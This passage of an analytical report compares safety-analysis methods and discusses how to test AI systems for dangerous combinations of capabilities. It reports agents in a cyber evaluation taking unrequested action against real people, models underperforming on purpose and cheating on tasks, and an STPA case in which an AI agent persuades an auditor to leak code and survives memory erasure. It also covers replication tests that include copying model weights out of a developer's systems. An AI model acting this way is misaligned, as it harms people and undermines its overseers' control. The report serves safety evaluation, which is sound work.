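The Moerdijk accident is good evidence that checking each part for failure is not enough. It is weaker evidence for STPA, because Leveson did the analysis afterwards. A team that used STPA beforehand might have shared the belief that the reaction was impossible, and so seen no danger in warming the reactor.

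### A collision-avoidance system

The most detailed comparison of the two methods is *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017). It examines a system that warns a driver of an imminent crash and brakes the car if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A second, who had long experience of FMEA, used FMEA to analyse it from the same documents without looking at the earlier results.

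The two lists were almost equally long, with 22 hazards from STPA and 21 from FMEA. In two cases, a pair of FMEA hazards matched a single STPA hazard, so together the lists contain 30 distinct hazards. (The paper's text gives 13 shared hazards and nine that only STPA revealed, but its detailed comparison and percentages support the counts below.)

| Kind of hazard | STPA only | FMEA only | Both |
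|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Software | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Component failure | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distinct hazards | 11 | 8 | 11 |

The columns add up to more than their totals because some hazards belong to several kinds. In the first row, which matters most for combination hazards, STPA leads by only two cases. FMEA has a known weakness with these hazards because it considers one cause of an effect at a time, as Sulaman and colleagues note.

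FMEA also found hazards that would be dangerous to miss. Only the FMEA list included an attacker who impersonates a measuring device and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. The analyst gave the braking failure a priority score of 80, the highest for any hazard. The STPA list generally gave more detailed causes, and it alone included unnecessary braking caused by a false signal.

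The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. FMEA revealed 19 of the 30 distinct hazards, and STPA revealed 11 of those 19, or 58%. If STPA also revealed 58% of all the hazards in the system, the total would be about 38, and both analysts would have missed eight. The true number is probably higher, because a hazard that is easy to notice with one method is often easy to notice with the other.

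The two analyses took about the same time, although the researchers estimated this afterwards and did not measure it precisely. A larger problem is that each method had only one analyst. Some of the differences between their results may come from the analysts, since even two analysts both using FMEA would not have produced identical lists.

### Other comparisons

A controlled experiment separates the effect of the method from that of the analyst somewhat better. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis once, on a different system each time (train doors, anti-lock brakes, and equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft). Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works back to the smallest sets of events that would cause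 it, much as a backward search finds minimal unsafe sets.

| | Fault tree analysis | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | Losses | Parts | Losses |
| Share of all safety requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the different types of requirement | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Average time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA came first on both measures of what the students found, but fault tree analysis, which also starts from losses, came last, so starting from losses cannot by itself explain STPA's lead. STPA's standard questions about each command may matter more. Sulaman and colleagues thought these questions had made software hazards easier to identify.

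STPA took the students 23% longer than FMEA, but the share of requirements per minute was still about 10% higher with STPA. The sessions lasted two hours, so the groups that used STPA may have run out of time.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of the real total that a method finds. But the three figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of everything the students wrote down, with duplicates counted separately. They show which method produced the longest lists, but not how much each method missed. The students also had little experience of safety analysis, and the study had only nine group results.

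Counts are even harder to interpret when the methods produce different kinds of item. In *A system safety analysis of tomographic treatment*, Yamaguchi (2017) compared the methods on a radiotherapy machine and found 99 unsafe control actions and 10 causal scenarios with STPA, and 74 failure modes with FMEA. Unsafe control actions and failure modes are not equivalent, so the larger number does not show that STPA revealed more dangers. It is more useful to know that the FMEA listed only human causes, while the STPA also covered equipment, organisation and management. Leveson supervised this thesis, and Sulaman and colleagues observe that people involved in developing STPA had carried out earlier comparisons that favoured it.

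A later study, Koivisto's *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2025), found little advantage in using STPA on a backup cooling system for spent fuel at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. STPA could identify all 40 failure modes in the plant's existing FMEA, which covered 27 components. It also described more fully how operators might make mistakes. For example, the plant's risk model used a single probability for an operator either failing to notice that the system is needed or failing to run it properly.

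Koivisto concludes that the benefits did not justify the extra time. STPA produced many scenarios even for this simple system, and it has no built-in way to rank them. But the cooling system has no automated control, so unlike an AI agent with a dozen tools, it has few of the software interactions that STPA is meant to reveal.

### A better yardstick than a count

A long list of hazards is useful only if it includes the ones that later cause harm. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) therefore suggests comparing the causes analysts identified with the hazards people report over a system's lifetime.

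Leveson describes a comparison of this kind at a fertilizer plant. Before the plant opened, a team of experts studied its carbon dioxide removal system using HAZOP, a method that looks for departures from normal operation, such as too little flow. They recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, and the team had not identified one of the contributing factors, which concerned when a gas supply valve should close. Researchers then had an experienced STPA team analyse the same system without telling them about the fire.

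Both teams identified ordinary physical failures, such as a blocked valve. According to Leveson, the most important difference was what the HAZOP team had not adequately considered. This design is stronger than a count because the fire revealed a real flaw that neither team knew about. But the researchers chose the case after HAZOP had already missed something, which put it at a disadvantage. A fairer test would use both methods on many new systems and wait to see what went wrong.

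### STPA applied to an AI company

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to a published argument that monitoring and other safeguards would stop an AI agent from leaking a company's code. The company in this argument lets the agent do research without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy.

Mylius listed six possible losses and selected one to analyse, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. Mylius assumed that an existing threat model would supply 18 hazards, and chose the one in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. Mylius then drew a diagram of who controls what, which included the agent, the software around it, the monitoring systems, a human auditor and the team responsible for shutting the agent down. Finally, Mylius applied STPA's questions to each command and analysed four of the unsafe control actions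 in detail.

| Kind of cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Human | The agent persuades the auditor to approve something suspicious |
| Organisational | Security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown |
| Operational | Pressure to finish research conflicts with security rules |
| Technical | A bug prevents the agent's memory from being fully erased |
| Feedback | Nobody checks whether the erasure worked |

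A test of the model's capabilities would miss most of these causes. The auditor example is close to a combination hazard because it requires an agent that can persuade, a way for it to reach the auditor, and an auditor who gives in. Mylius adds that the company in this scenario neither rotates its auditors nor has anyone check their decisions. The company could therefore make the leak less likely without changing the model.

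The study is a demonstration by one analyst on one case. Nobody analysed the same argument with another method, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The original argument was a sketch and not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is not very surprising. Mylius also chose the four unsafe control actions to show a cross-section of causes, which partly explains why the table is so varied. How often any of them occurs in a real AI company is unknown.

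Mylius recommends that a developer test whether the method is worth the effort by having one or two people try it on a single threat model, compare the results with those of the developer's current process, and record the time spent. In a similar pilot on the reliability of Google's services, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects that, if found earlier, would probably have allowed Google to prevent at least four major incidents. That is a good result for so little work, but the estimate is Google's own and concerns conventional software.

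### How far the comparison carries

The engineers in these studies knew what parts their systems had. The collision-avoidance system, for example, has a fixed set of sensors and controllers, and its documents describe the signals that pass between them. AI developers, however, discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and some only after customers have used it for months.

STPA is less affected by this problem than a method that needs a complete list of abilities, because its diagram shows which commands an agent can give. Those commands depend largely on the agent's tools and accounts, which the deployer can list. The advantage shrinks when a tool is very general. "Run this program" is a single command on the diagram, but it covers almost anything a computer can do, so asking whether it could be dangerous gives an answer too broad to be useful.

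Systems that learn may also need a more elaborate analysis. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with an extended version that also examines how developers built the system and, in detail, what its machine-learning parts do. The extended version revealed more hazards, but it took longer and was more complex.

AI products also change after release, as the catalyst at Moerdijk did. A customer can add a payment tool to an agent in an afternoon, which makes any analysis that assumed the agent could not spend money out of date. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a safety analysis and watching for signs that they no longer hold. A company could do this easily for agents it runs itself, but a developer whose customers connect their own tools may never learn that an assumption has failed. A developer that releases a model's weights publicly is even less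 likely to find out.

Engineers can also usually assume that the people in charge of a system want to prevent the loss. That holds for the company in Mylius's example, but in the impersonation fraud the gang controls the agent and wants the victim to pay. Leveson argues that STPA can deal with deliberate harm too. An analyst would focus on the controllers who might intervene, such as a bank that approves a transfer it should have stopped, or a developer that suspends the gang's account a week too late. This would identify good places to stop the fraud, but the analyst would still have to trace the gang's route to the money to learn which of the agent's skills make the fraud possible.

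## How can a combination be tested and given a threshold?

Once analysts suspect that a combination of capabilities is dangerous, testers have to find out whether a real system can cause the harm, and the developer has to decide which test result should trigger stronger safeguards. Both are harder for a combination than for a single capability, because a system can do well when each capability is tested separately but still fail at the full task, or fail a test of a capability that the task turns out not to need.

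### Three kinds of assessment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three kinds of assessment that developers commonly use.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model that was safe to release without safeguards, the developer can infer that the new model is safe too. For a combination, the inference holds only if the new model is no better at any component, no cheaper to run, and connected to the same tools. A model that scores slightly below its predecessor on every benchmark but costs a tenth as much could still make the impersonation fraud profitable.

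The Forum recognises that a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need its own assessment even in a model that looks weaker on older benchmarks. But it adds that basic computer use might need no extra testing if it doesn't meaningfully expand what an attacker could already do. Whether it does depends on what else the attacker has, since basic computer use would be the last missing component for a gang whose agent can do everything except operate a bank's website.

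A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability that experts consider an obstacle to severe harm, as OpenAI did when it tested Astra's laboratory skill. If every route to the harm requires that ability and the model lacks it, the combination is incomplete, however strong the model's other abilities are. The Forum warns that experts may choose the wrong bottleneck. It also notes that these assessments typically cover one model at a time, although an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for the practical details. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the US policy research organisation RAND, describes an AI model that saved time and money by building on progress a different model had made against the same target.

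In a threat simulation assessment, a model or people using it carry out a large part of the harmful operation in a safe setting, as in the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. Only this assessment measures the combination directly, without assuming which part is the bottleneck. It still differs from real life, because testers replace the most dangerous steps with harmless ones and, as in that trial, supply the equipment. It is also so expensive that the Forum suggests using it periodically to gauge the overall risk from AI, instead of for every model.

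Developers can use the three assessments in sequence, although the Forum says that practice is often less orderly. A relative assessment is usually enough for models behind the frontier. Stronger models also get a bottleneck assessment, and developers run a simulation only for those that overcome every identifiable bottleneck. This saves money, but testing of a model with only ordinary skills would stop before the simulation, the only one of the three that could reveal a combination hazard. A developer could avoid this by running a few simulations for particular harms, such as automated fraud, regardless of how the model ranks.

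### What component scores can settle

Suppose an operation has six necessary steps, and an agent succeeds at each one 90% of the time. If failures are independent, the agent completes 53% of operations (0.9 multiplied by itself for six steps). Without that assumption, the completion rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. In 100 operations, each step fails ten times. If all six steps fail in the same ten operations, the other 90 succeed, but if each step fails in a different ten, 60 operations fail and 40 succeed.

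If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that they all succeed is at most *p* and at least 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), or zero if that number is negative.

| Success rate of each of six steps | Lowest possible for the whole | If steps are independent | Highest possible for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 26% | 80% |
| 90% | 40% | 53% | 90% |
| 95% | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| 99% | 94% | 94% | 99% |

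An agent that scores 80% on every component could therefore complete the whole operation anywhere from 0% to 80% of the time. This range is narrow only when the agent is nearly perfect at every step.

The actual success rate can fall anywhere in the range. Suspicious victims are hard to deceive at every stage, which concentrates failures in the same cases and moves the rate towards the top. If one victim is hard to research and another is hard to talk to, failures are spread across more cases and the rate moves towards the bottom.

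Even these limits are reliable only if testers measured each step under the conditions of the full operation. A conversation test might supply an accurate profile of the victim, whereas a real fraud agent has to use whatever its own research produced. The full operation could then succeed less than 40% of the time. A scaffold that lets the agent retry failed steps could raise the success rate above 90%.

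The upper limit is more useful to a developer, because a system can't succeed more often than it manages its weakest necessary step. But someone has to show that the step is necessary. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 jointly with its British counterpart in July. One benchmark used 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The network was weakly defended, so the attack evidently did not require exploits of that difficulty. A developer who treated this skill as a necessary step in a network intrusion would have wrongly concluded that Kimi K3 was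 incapable of one.

### Testing replication in parts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a partner in that evaluation, has tested both individual capabilities and combinations of them. For RepliBench, published in April 2025, it divided autonomous replication into four stages: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing the copy elsewhere, and keeping it running. It wrote 20 families of tasks to cover these stages.

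The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest version of nine. AISI concluded that the models it tested posed no credible threat of replicating themselves, partly because they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Several generations of models have followed, so these scores are out of date.

A set of component tests like this is most informative while the model clearly lacks some component. Once it passes every part, testers learn little about whether it could do them all in a row. RepliBench's scoring also makes a pass less informative, because it counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds only 7% of the time would get credit for the task about half the time. Allowing ten tries is reasonable for renting a server, where a failure does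 little harm, but much less reasonable for stealing model weights, where the first failure may alert the security staff.

### Testing attacks from start to finish

AISI's cyber ranges test whole attack sequences. A range is a simulated computer network with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit one after another. The agent starts with access to the network, and testers record how many steps it completes. The Last Ones, the range that Kimi K3 completed once, has about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

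AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports how models did on single tasks and on ranges, which require them to combine skills. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest single tasks, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. But it completed the range The Last Ones in only six of ten attempts and a harder range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at the single tasks and completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The difference is only a rough measure of how hard it is to combine skills, because AISI did not build the ranges from the six tasks and allowed up to 100 million tokens on a range but only 2.5 million on a task.

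*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September paper by the security company Irregular, supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 narrow hacking challenges at least once, but averaged 59% on a set of complete attack scenarios. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since "at least once" is an easier standard than an average.

A threshold for a combination should be based on how often a model completes the whole sequence, with average progress as an early warning. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in The Last Ones. That average could come from ten runs that all stopped in the middle, or from a few complete attacks and many early failures. An attacker who can try hundreds of networks cares only about the complete attacks.

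In the latest results, little remains of the gap between performing the parts of a task and completing the whole. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, covers AISI's hardest range so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted route. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI gave the agents only the objective and control of the network's research section. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. As of April, no model before Mythos Preview had completed even the weakly defended range.

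AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. A misconfigured router also let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers, a step that the designers had meant to include. An end-to-end test has this weakness in general. An agent may find a shortcut, and its success then proves only that it can do what the shortcut required. Testers have to read the record of each run to learn which skills the agent combined. (A real attacker would be happy with the shortcut.)

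Realistic tests can themselves be dangerous. In a cyber evaluation that AISI reported in August, agents took sustained action against real people, which their task did not call for. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools an attacker would have. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access and introduced live monitoring, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Restricting internet access makes a test safer but also takes away something an attacker could use, so the agent may look less dangerous than it would be in an attacker's hands.

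### Removing one part at a time

An end-to-end success shows that a system can cause the harm, but not that the harm comes from a combination. To show that, testers need a removal test, which measures how often the system succeeds when each component is taken away. For the fraud agent, they would run the complete agent and six versions that each lack one component. If the success rate falls from 40% to 10% without research on the victims but only to 38% without custom code, the research is part of the combination and the coding probably isn't.

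A removal test needs about 80 runs of each version to reliably tell a 40% success rate from a 20% one, or 560 runs for all seven versions. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $94,000. Ten runs per version would be much cheaper, but a difference between four successes and two could easily be due to chance.

Testers can easily remove tools and accounts by disconnecting them, but they cannot remove planning from a language model without affecting its other abilities. Instead, they can have a fixed script or a much weaker model do the planning. A poor substitute may disrupt the other steps, for example by giving the agent confusing instructions, and so make planning look more important than it is.

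Testers can check for this by making the component better instead of worse. If a skilled person takes over the planning and the success rate hardly changes, the agent's own planning was already good enough. If the rate jumps, planning was the bottleneck, and a future model that plans better could make the operation much more dangerous.

Removal tests also help developers choose safeguards. The best component to restrict is one that the fraud needs but honest customers would barely miss. Blocking persuasive writing would make the agent useless to a sales department, but delaying large payments to new recipients might not.

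### Why a failed test does not prove inability

A system that fails ten times out of ten could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a success rate of 1%, testers would need 299 failures in a row, which would cost about $50,000 if each run cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's did on Zero Energy. In the earlier example, the fraud was profitable when one attempt in a thousand succeeded, and ruling out that rate would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

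Testers may also set the token limit too low to show what an agent can do. GPT-5.5 did not always solve one of AISI's six longest tasks within the limit of 2.5 million tokens, but it solved that task on every attempt when AISI lifted the limit. Results can also differ between versions of a model that share a name. No model had completed Cooling Tower until AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview.

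Low scores can come from refusals or deliberate underperformance, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check for both. It also suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, since users may find better prompts and tools within months of a release. This period should probably be shorter for a combination, because an improvement to any one component can make the result obsolete.

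### Four possible triggers

Developers could use four kinds of trigger for combinations. Nobody appears to have published false-alarm rates for them, so the estimates in the table are based on reasoning. A false alarm is a warning about a system that would not lead to the harm.

| Trigger | What it would catch | False alarms | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joint threshold on several capabilities | A combination that somebody has named | Few for a test of the whole operation, many for a checklist of ordinary skills | The developer, before release |
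| A lower threshold for one capability when another is present | Systems that are strong in one respect and moderate in another | Many, since most such systems have honest uses | The developer, or whoever connects the tools |
| A general measure of autonomy | Broad progress, including towards unnamed combinations | Nearly every leading model, once the level is common | The developer, ideally with an outside evaluator |
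| Signals from use after release | Combinations that nobody predicted | Most alerts, because misuse is rare | The developer, banks, security agencies and police |

The simplest joint threshold is a checklist that requires a set level on every skill. Suppose half of new models reach the level on each of five skills. About 3% of models would reach all five if the skills were unrelated, but half would if the same models reached the level on every skill. New models usually improve at many things together, so the real figure is likely to be closer to half. The fraud requires only modest skills, so every leading model would cross the threshold and the developer would learn nothing from the result.

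A threshold on the whole operation is more selective. Under OpenAI's threshold for hacking, a model can reach the Critical level by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". A range such as Zero Energy comes close to testing this directly. For fraud, a natural threshold is the point at which the average takings per attempt in a simulation exceed the cost of the attempt. This would take account of price and human labour as well as skill, but it would need updating whenever banks improved their defences.

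OpenAI's joint tiers for loss of control include no rule for classifying a model with one high skill and one low one. A developer can handle such models with a conditional threshold, where the limit for one skill depends on the level of another. For example, a developer might require extra safeguards at 80 points on a hacking test, but at 60 for a model that can work unattended for a day. A model with 70 points would then need the safeguards only if it could work unattended for that long. The developer still has to guess in advance which pairs of skills matter.

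The condition can also be an affordance. For example, a developer might lower its threshold for persuasion when an agent can make payments. If one in 10,000 such agents belonged to a criminal, the rule would flag 9,999 agents with honest owners for each one owned by a criminal. The rule is workable only if the response to a flag is minor, such as checking the customer's identity. The developer can apply it only if the payment tool connects through the developer's own service.

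### Task length as a warning sign

The best-known general measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an agent completes 50% of the time. It measures task difficulty, and METR warns that it does not show how long an agent can work unsupervised.

Long tasks require planning, coding, tool use and recovery from mistakes, so a rising time horizon is a sign that these ordinary skills have begun to work together. Developers can track it without first naming a harm. But METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which don't resemble winning a stranger's trust. The measure could also miss an operation made of many short tasks, which becomes dangerous when attempts get cheaper.

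By mid-2026, leading models had become too capable for METR's existing tasks, and METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

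In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that leading models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did less well when success was a matter of judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

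The time horizon is better for measuring the pace of progress than for determining when a model crosses a threshold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, or about four months of progress at the current pace. Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

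Performance on real work may lag much further behind. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies' data are the better guide, an alarm based on METR's measure would go off about a year and a half early. Part of that gap may not apply to crime, because a fraudster only has to succeed sometimes, while an employer wants work that fits a complicated organisation.

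Anthropic once had a trigger of this kind, a checkpoint in its 2024 policy for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A working week is five times the upper end of that range, so every leading model would set it off today. Such a checkpoint is a useful prompt to look for new combinations, but it works only once, so a developer would have to keep raising it as models improved.

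Anthropic's present threshold for automated research instead depends on how much AI speeds up the company's own progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when capabilities advance twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. Outsiders can't easily check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. If only the developer can check whether a threshold has been crossed, the developer also decides whether to act on it.

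### Signals after release

Monitoring after release can catch dangerous combinations that nobody thought to test. Anthropic learned of the North Korean remote-worker fraud and the Chinese espionage campaign from how people used its models. But monitoring can detect misuse only after somebody has started to cause harm or prepare for it.

Most alerts will be false even if the detector is good. Suppose 100 of a developer's million customers are running frauds, and the detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging one honest customer in a thousand. It would flag about 1,090 customers, roughly 1,000 of them honest. Automatically closing those accounts would be unfair, but a small team could review them in a few weeks. If the team confirms any cases, the developer could then build a simulation of the operation and set a joint threshold for the next model.

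The signs of a combination are often scattered among organisations. In the fraud, the developer sees the conversations, the bank sees the payments, and the telephone company sees the calls. If the gang uses models from two developers, each developer sees only some of the conversations. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the model's developer sees nothing, and only the banks, the police and the victims can notice the fraud.
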